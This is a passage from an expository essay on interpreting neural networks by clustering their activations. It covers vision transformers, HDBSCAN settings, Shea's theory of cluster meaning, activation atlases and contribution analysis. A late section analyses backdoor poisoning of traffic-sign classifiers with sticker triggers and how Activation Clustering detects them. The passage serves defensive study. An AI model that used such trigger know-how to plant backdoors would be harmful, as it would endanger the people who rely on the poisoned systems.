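| ViT-Small | None (random weights) | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| ViT-Small | Chest X-rays | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| ViT-Small | STL-10, a small set of everyday photographs | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| ViT-Small | DINO, without labels | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| ViT-Small | DINOv2, without labels, on many more images | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| ViT-Small | ImageNet, with labels | 69.5% | 64.1% |
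| ViT-Base (larger) | ImageNet, with labels | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Training on ImageNet raised ViT-Small's score by 23 percentage points on VOC12 and 16 on COCO, and neither the data nor the algorithm can explain that gain. But the untrained network already reached about two-thirds of the trained score on VOC12 and three-quarters on COCO. Without this comparison, the untrained network's score of 47% might have looked like evidence that it had learned to recognise objects.

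A network may have learned a lot even if its clusters match objects poorly. The ViT-Base trained to classify ImageNet produced clusters that matched objects no better than those of an untrained ViT-Small. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that it was too large for the task and learned features that k-means can't easily separate. Size alone can't be the reason, because a ViT-Base trained with DINOv2 scored 64% on both collections.

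In a second experiment, Boubekki and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays. For some of the networks, they put a small black box on every training image without pneumonia, which created an easy shortcut. They then clustered each network's activations for the same X-rays. In the networks trained with boxes, one or two clusters covered the area around the box. In one of these networks, trained without randomly altered copies of the images, the clusters no longer separated most of the organs when a box was present. The illustration uses only two X-rays, but it shows how clustering could reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

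*Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) tracks how clusters change during training. It studies networks that learn without labels by being trained to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. The activations for these copies clustered early, and that clustering then stopped improving. Activations for images of the same class kept moving closer together throughout training, although the training objective did not use class labels.

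Training can also create clusters that mean nothing to people. *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning* (2021) includes networks trained on images with random labels. Their activations formed distinct clusters that matched the labels, at least in two-dimensional plots. A cluster that appears only after training comes from training, but its members may have nothing in common except the label the network memorised.

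### Changing the settings

Even when training has shaped the activations, the clusters can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Tuononen and colleagues varied HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size on one layer of DeepRx. The table shows how many of the 40,000 signals ended up in no cluster.

| Minimum cluster size | 2022 method | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 721 | 316 |
| 5 | 1,614 | 6,885 |
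| 7 | 11,007 | 22,137 |
| 9 | 8,659 | 24,623 |
| 11 | 8,935 | 18,543 |
| 13 | 37,495 | 18,595 |

With the refined version, raising the minimum from three to seven increased the share left out from under 1% to 55%. In another layer, clustering the activations directly gave 139 clusters, while first reducing them to five dimensions with UMAP gave 1,176. Some of the 139 clusters corresponded to very low or very high SNR, but the 1,176 had no clear physical meaning. Tuononen and colleagues suspect UMAP had split a continuous shape into pieces.

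Preparing the activations differently can also split a concept across clusters or merge it with another. In an early layer of Inception-V3, Bäuerle and colleagues found three clusters of images with artificial white backgrounds when they averaged each channel. When they recorded each channel's average and standard deviation, most of these images fell into one cluster. When they recorded only each channel's highest value, the images shared a cluster with others that merely contained bright areas. But the most persistent clusters tended to appear with every method. Using more images generally produced more and finer clusters, so the number of clusters isn't a fixed property of a layer.

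Whether a concept appears can depend on k, the number of clusters. Boubekki and colleagues clustered a photograph of a person in front of a car 20 times with each network and averaged the results. For a network trained on STL-10, which has a class for cars but none for people, the person's outline appeared with ten clusters but blended into the background with five. For a network trained on ImageNet, the outline appeared with both five and ten clusters, and for an untrained network it didn't appear.

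How well clusters match the true classes can also depend on the layer. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) compared ResNet-50 networks trained with two different loss functions. Their clusters matched the classes about equally well through most of the network, but one loss function gave worse matches in the last few layers. The ranking of networks can also depend on what the clusters are compared with. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that larger versions of one type of vision transformer, trained to fill in missing parts of images, gave purer clusters of whole images but worse clusters of object parts.

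Random seeds affect both the clustering and the network. Boubekki and colleagues saw little difference between k-means runs with different starting points, but in Rumbelow's work, changing the order in which activations arrived changed the regions enough to determine whether an intervention worked. There is less evidence about retraining the network. Three NETtalk networks produced nearly the same cluster tree, but of the five networks Tamang trained on clean CIFAR-10, two produced false alarms and three did not.

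## Overview of processing or partition of representations

A cluster that passes all these controls may still be nothing more than a group of similar vectors. Calling the clusters an overview of how the network processes its inputs takes an argument with three premises:

1. A layer represents inputs in the same cluster alike.
2. Later layers respond to which cluster an input is in.
3. Researchers can state the steps from clusters in one layer to clusters in the next.

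If all three hold, a short list of rules, such as "windows, a crane and water lead to *fireboat*", could describe the network without the individual numbers. If only the first holds, the clusters are just a way to sort one layer's vectors.

### Clusters that carry meaning

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) makes the fullest case for an overview of processing. Shea asks which states inside a network carry meaning. The usual answer had been that single units do, each standing for a feature of the input. Shea objects that these features are often complicated jumbles, that they differ between networks trained on the same task, and that the same method would find "meanings" in a network with random weights.

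Shea proposes clusters instead, and argues for them again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). Shea argues that clusters do everything a good description of a network should: they leave out the details of particular weights, capture something about the mechanism, apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help to explain why the network gets new inputs right.

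The next layer's weights stay fixed after training, so it processes nearby activation vectors similarly. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 computes sums of 1 and 1.2 for the vectors (1, 1) and (1.1, 1). When a new input falls in an existing cluster, the network therefore processes it like the inputs already there. If the new input shares with them the property that matters for the task, the network's answer will be right.

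For Shea, a cluster's meaning is the property that its members share, that distinguishes them from other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to the output. In NETtalk, one such property is being a vowel. On this account, the hidden layer would misrepresent a consonant that landed in the vowel cluster, even if the output happened to be correct.

This argument relies mainly on nearness between activations, which doesn't require clusters. A network whose activations form a continuous band, as DeepRx's did, could also handle a new input by treating it like its neighbours. Shea claims only that clusters carry meaning where they explain success on new inputs, not that every network has them.

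Shea also says that a network has no such carriers of meaning before training, yet Kolen found clear clusters in untrained recurrent networks. Shea's definition excludes these clusters because it counts only inputs that the trained network classifies correctly. But it doesn't require checking whether the same clusters existed before training.

### Comparing networks by their distances

Shea joined a dispute over whether a vector's position in activation space could give it meaning. Paul Churchland thought it could. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that if each unit's axis stands for a feature, a network with an extra unit has an extra feature, so its states can't mean the same as those of the smaller network, just as "wet and drinkable" doesn't mean the same as "wet, drinkable and H2O".

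An experiment by Laakso and Cottrell (2000), which Shea describes in detail, seemed to offer Churchland a solution. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks had between 1 and 10 hidden units and received the colours in four different encodings. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden vectors of all 196,251 pairs of samples and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. They then compared the networks' rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.

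Networks with at least three hidden units ranked the pairs very similarly, whatever their size or encoding. The input encodings were much less similar to one another, so they don't fully explain the agreement. Churchland concluded that a vector gets its meaning partly from its position relative to other vectors, rather than from its position along each unit's axis.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. If Nixon is comatose on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Shea accepts that talk of similar meanings makes sense only if meanings can also be identical, and proposes that two clusters have identical meanings if they track the same property, however many units each network has. By this test, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's scale is strong evidence of shared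 meaning, but networks can share meanings without one.

A perfect similarity score between two networks can mislead when two properties always occur together in the data. Suppose every red shape is a circle and every blue shape is a square. One network represents only colour, and another represents only shape. Both put the red circles in one place and the blue squares in another, so their distances and clusters match exactly. However, the first network would group a red square with the red circles, while the second would group it with the blue squares.

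This may also be a practical problem. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues studied representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that also compares systems by which inputs each one responds to similarly. They show how wrong inferences about mechanism could explain some of the method's contradictory findings on brains and deep networks. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing similarity measures in the field and treats as open the question of how to use them to understand mechanisms.

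*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's comparison to many more networks. Networks with small hidden layers could classify faces accurately but differed in which faces they represented as similar, whereas those with 80 hidden units were consistent with one another. Networks can therefore perform well without representing the same inputs as similar, and the result for colours doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

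Townsend's colour networks, on the other hand, agreed well. Some learned to classify hue, others saturation and others lightness, all from the same measurements of reflected light. The arrangement of the hidden vectors depended on the task, and it matched the arrangement of human colour judgements. Townsend concludes that this arrangement explains the networks better than clusters do. Clusters for lightness would separate light, medium and dark samples, but would not show that medium lies between the other two.

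### Different clusters, same answers

All these comparisons depend on distance, which depends on the scale of each unit. Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs give the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). With k = 2, k-means splits them by the first number, because the squared distances to the cluster means then sum to 1, compared with 9 for a split by the second.

Now multiply the second unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Each unit in the next layer receives the same total as before:

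w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = w₁a₁ + (w₂/10)(10a₂)

The network's output is therefore unchanged for every input. But the vectors are now (0, 0), (0, 10), (3, 0) and (3, 10), and k-means splits them by the second number, because that gives a sum of squared distances to the cluster means of 9, compared with 100 for splitting by the first.

This change is easy to make in a network that uses rectified linear units, which set negative sums to zero and leave positive sums unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. This wouldn't work in NETtalk, because its hidden values can't exceed 1.

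Only the size of one intermediate number has changed, as if it were now measured in millimetres instead of centimetres. The processing is otherwise the same, but inputs that used to share a cluster no longer do. Laakso and Cottrell's ranking also changes, with the closest pairs now differing only in the first number instead of only in the second.

Bäuerle and colleagues divide each channel by its largest value, which turns the activations of both networks into (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This removes the effect of scale, but the two splits are now equally good, and the activations don't show which one matters to the network's computation.

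The outgoing weights do show this. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman describe contribution analysis, a method Sanger introduced in 1989. A unit's contribution to an output is its activation times the weight connecting it to that output, times the sign of the correct answer. A large activation contributes little if the weight is small, and vice versa. The table leaves out the sign and gives the original network outgoing weights of 1 and 6.

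| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0), (3, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 10), (3, 0), (3, 10) |
| K-means splits the activations by | First number | Second number |
| Outgoing weights | 1 and 6 | 1 and 0.6 |
| Contributions | (0, 0), (0, 6), (3, 0), (3, 6) | (0, 0), (0, 6), (3, 0), (3, 6) |
| K-means splits the contributions by | Second number | Second number |

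The contributions are identical in both networks because the change in weight cancels the change in activation. Clustering the contributions therefore gives the same groups for both, and the groups reflect what has the larger effect on the output.

Shultz and Elman analyzed contributions in three networks trained on a task with two inputs between 0 and 1, where the network should answer "yes" if exactly one input is above 0.5. The networks' solutions differed in detail. After principal component analysis, the contributions in all three formed four clusters of 25 inputs, one for each combination of high and low values.

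One problem with contribution analysis is that it covers only one output at a time, so a classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 sets of contributions for the same layer. Another is that contributions can cancel out. An input with contributions of 5 and −5 has the same total effect on the output as one with 0 and 0, although their contributions are far apart.

Multiplying contributions by the sign of the correct answer also brings in information that the network doesn't have. A contribution of 2 when the correct answer is "yes" and a contribution of −2 when it is "no" both become 2. In a task with two interlocking spirals, Shultz and Elman found that points on opposite spirals looked alike for this reason, and they suggested that skipping this multiplication might sometimes be better.

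As another remedy, Shea proposed measuring distance in a layer by how much difference it makes to the next layer, which would also remove the effect of scale. But Shea added that researchers should decide whether to merge or divide clusters partly by what the clusters would mean, so that each ends up with a simple meaning. Those simple meanings are then hard to use as evidence that the network is organised that way.

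### Whether later layers respond to clusters

Even with the right measure of distance, a later layer might not treat a cluster as a unit. Townsend points out that networks transform individual activation vectors, not regions of activation space. If a cluster contains the values 1, 2 and 3, and the outgoing weight is 2, the next layer receives 2, 4 and 6, because no step replaces the values with their centroid.

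Shea compares clusters to voltage ranges in a digital computer, which might treat anything below 1.4 volts as 0 and anything above as 1. The circuits ignore differences within each range, so an engineer can ignore them too. A neural network's weights, however, pass on differences within a cluster. Shea admits that the comparison is inexact and suggests a second, finer level of description for cases where the position within a cluster matters.

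Shea also gives a more modest version of the theory, in which the basic items are the cluster centres and every activation vector is a combination of them. This avoids Townsend's objection, but it no longer partitions the vectors into separate groups. A zebra's leg in short grass would be 0.6 stripes and 0.4 grass, as it was under NMF.

Another option, which Townsend attributes to Azhar (2016), is to draw the boundaries where the network's answer changes. In one of Azhar's examples, the output unit has weights 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.3, so the answer changes where 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0. The vectors (0, 0) and (0, −0.2) are close together, but they belong to different regions because their sums are 0.3 and −0.3. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) are seven times as far apart but share a region, because their sums, 0.3 and 5.3, are both positive.

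By definition, the network's answer depends on which of these regions a vector is in, so we learn little from the regions that we couldn't learn from the answers. A cluster such as NETtalk's vowels is more interesting because no output unit stands for "vowel".

Gaps between clusters can also result from how the units work. Townsend fed up to 100,000 random inputs to a colour network whose hidden units produce values between 0 and 1. The activations spread over the whole space but crowded towards its edges, where the units' outputs level off. Since random inputs don't represent colours, crowding alone is poor evidence that the network has sorted anything into categories.

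Shea proposed a test of whether clusters matter to later processing. Researchers would remove a cluster's direction from the activations and check two predictions. First, accuracy should drop to chance on inputs from that cluster and be largely unaffected on other inputs. Second, when an input combines several properties, only one should be lost, so the network would treat something hairy, tame and docile as just hairy and tame.

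The prediction about other inputs guards against directions that all the vectors share, which were a problem with RoBERTa's centroids. But as with the interventions on refusal and on Qwen's activations, even a perfect result would show only that the direction matters. There is still no evidence that later layers respond to the boundaries between clusters.

### Maps of a whole layer

The best-known attempt at an overview doesn't use a clustering algorithm. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made maps of InceptionV1, an earlier relative of the network that Ghorbani and colleagues studied. The procedure was:

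1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record one activation vector from a random position in each.
2. Arrange the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, so that similar ones are usually close together.
3. Lay a grid over the arrangement and average the vectors in each cell.
4. For each cell, generate an image that produces activations similar to the average.
5. Estimate which classes the cell supports, by multiplying each activation by the rate at which it raises a class's score.

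The result looks like a map with regions for animal heads, fur, beaches, text and fruit. The last step extends the idea of a contribution to layers further from the output, where it is only approximate.

Carter and colleagues say that an activation atlas shows only the kinds of activation that occur in the sampled data. If none of the million photographs contained a backdoor's trigger, the atlas would have no region for it. Their description of atlases as "a new kind of overview of what neural networks can represent" is therefore too broad. Even an accurate map of everything a layer represents wouldn't show how the next layer uses it.

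The atlases give some idea of the steps between layers. In one middle layer, windows, cranes and water lie in separate parts of the map and all support the answer "fireboat", though the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. In another middle layer, sand and water are separate and both support "sandbar". Near the end of the network, they appear together in one cell.

These steps combine several groups, so a rule of the form "cluster A leads to cluster B" can't describe them. Windows lead to a fireboat in one photograph and a streetcar in another, depending on what else is there. Carter and colleagues say their maps lose this structure completely and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, so a reader has to work out the steps by eye.

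A cluster can also leave out information that the next step depends on. In the example of red and blue shapes, the clusters grouped the shapes by color but the output depended only on shape, so no rule based on those clusters could predict the output.

Tests supported some of the steps that people inferred from the atlases. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a shark-related feature that looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the image as a great white shark. They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The classification changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for the patch.

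Predicting strange mistakes from the inside of the network is impressive for a method that relies on people looking at pictures. But the evidence comes from one network, and Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons don't reveal such a patch. The estimates of which classes a cell supports probably explain much of the success, since a map of similar vectors wouldn't link baseballs to sharks.

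They also tried k-means and two other clustering algorithms, but thought the images made from the centroids were worse and harder to interpret. They admit that this judgement was subjective and that the choice between the approaches is still open.

### Inputs with several features

An input usually has more than one feature. Ten independent yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, so a partition would need 1,024 clusters to represent every combination, whereas ten directions would be enough.

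With fewer clusters, features are mixed together. One region might contain happy texts about sunshine, and another might contain happy texts about food. Each region separates happy texts from sad ones, but neither contains all the happy texts, so it seems wrong to call either the model's representation of happiness.

The model may have two representations of happiness, even though people use one word for it. A method that forced the two regions together might produce tidier results but describe the model less accurately.

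Both sides could be right about different models, and a partition isn't enough to distinguish those models. The table shows two possibilities for a layer with four units.

| Text | One representation of happiness | Two representations |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, about sunshine | (1, 5, 0, 0) | (1, 5, 0, 0) |
| Sad, about sunshine | (−1, 5, 0, 0) | (−1, 5, 0, 0) |
| Happy, about food | (1, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 1) |
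| Sad, about food | (−1, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 5, −1) |

In both models, k-means groups the texts by subject when k = 2 and puts each kind of text in its own cluster when k = 4. Adding (2, 0, 0, 0) turns the sad sunshine vector into the happy one in both models, but it makes the sad food vector happy only in the model with one representation. In the other model, the food vector's fourth entry stays at −1.

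Comparing directions between clusters can therefore reveal a shared direction that cluster membership doesn't show. Determining whether the model uses that direction would require checking its output after the change.

### How a trigger works

Chen and colleagues expected a "difference in mechanism" between poisoned and clean examples to show in the activations. In their tests, Activation Clustering separated the two groups almost perfectly.

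That result supports part of the claim. The last hidden layer had different activations for the two groups, and the output weights turned both into the same answer. But the separation doesn't show the effect of a trigger such as the sticker on a stop sign.

Suppose the last hidden layer has four units, which detect stop-sign features, speed-limit features, warning-sign features and the sticker. Each unit is either 0 or 1. Two networks share this layer but have different output weights:

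- **Network A** adds 3 to the speed-limit score when it detects the sticker.
- **Network B** subtracts 3 from the stop-sign score when it detects the sticker, and always adds 0.5 to the speed-limit score.

Otherwise, each type of feature adds 1 to its own class's score. The table lists the scores for speed limit, stop and warning, in that order.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | **1**, 0, 0 | **1.5**, 0, 0 |
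| Stop sign | 0, **1**, 0 | 0.5, **1**, 0 |
| Stop sign with sticker | **3**, 1, 0 | **0.5**, −2, 0 |
| Warning sign with sticker | **3**, 0, 1 | 0.5, −3, **1** |

The activations are the same in both networks, so Activation Clustering would find the same poisoned group. Both networks also give the same answers to the first three pictures. But in network A the sticker turns any sign into a speed limit, while in network B it only hides stop signs.

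Someone deciding whether a network already in use is dangerous on roads with other signs needs to know which it is, but a defender who plans to delete the poisoned examples and retrain the network doesn't.

### Between a chart and a diagram

Without further work, a set of clusters is neither a functional approximation, like the chart for the drinks machine, nor a structural one, like the diagram of its pipes.

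Assigning each cluster its most common answer gives a functional approximation, though possibly a poor one. For the red and blue shapes, this approximation would be right half the time.

To make a structural approximation, the researcher would also have to give rules for which clusters or directions in one layer produce which in the next, and show by intervention that the network's answer depends on those clusters or directions. The rules and interventions would provide most of the explanation.

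*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) discusses competence models, which offer a level of explanation between the two. A competence model describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It can specify much more than which outputs go with which inputs, but it leaves open which algorithm carries out the solution. It therefore describes a class of algorithms that have something important in common.

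A description at this level should stay the same when only the details change. Clusters seem well suited to this, because Shea chose them to describe what networks with different weights share. Clusters of contributions did stay the same when the network was rescaled, but clusters of raw activations changed, even though the rescaled network solved the problem in the same way as the original.

Clark also discusses how such a model could relate to a network. On Paul Smolensky's account, which Clark calls Newtonian, the model describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't use the knowledge in the model to produce it. On a "rogue" account, one part or aspect of the system does contain that knowledge.

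NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants could be approximately true, as Newtonian mechanics is. It would describe how the network pronounces most words, even though no step in the network depended on the division. Such an approximation is least reliable for exceptions. In Bullinaria's later network, "pint" lay next to "tint", so a reader who saw only the clusters would have expected the two words to rhyme.
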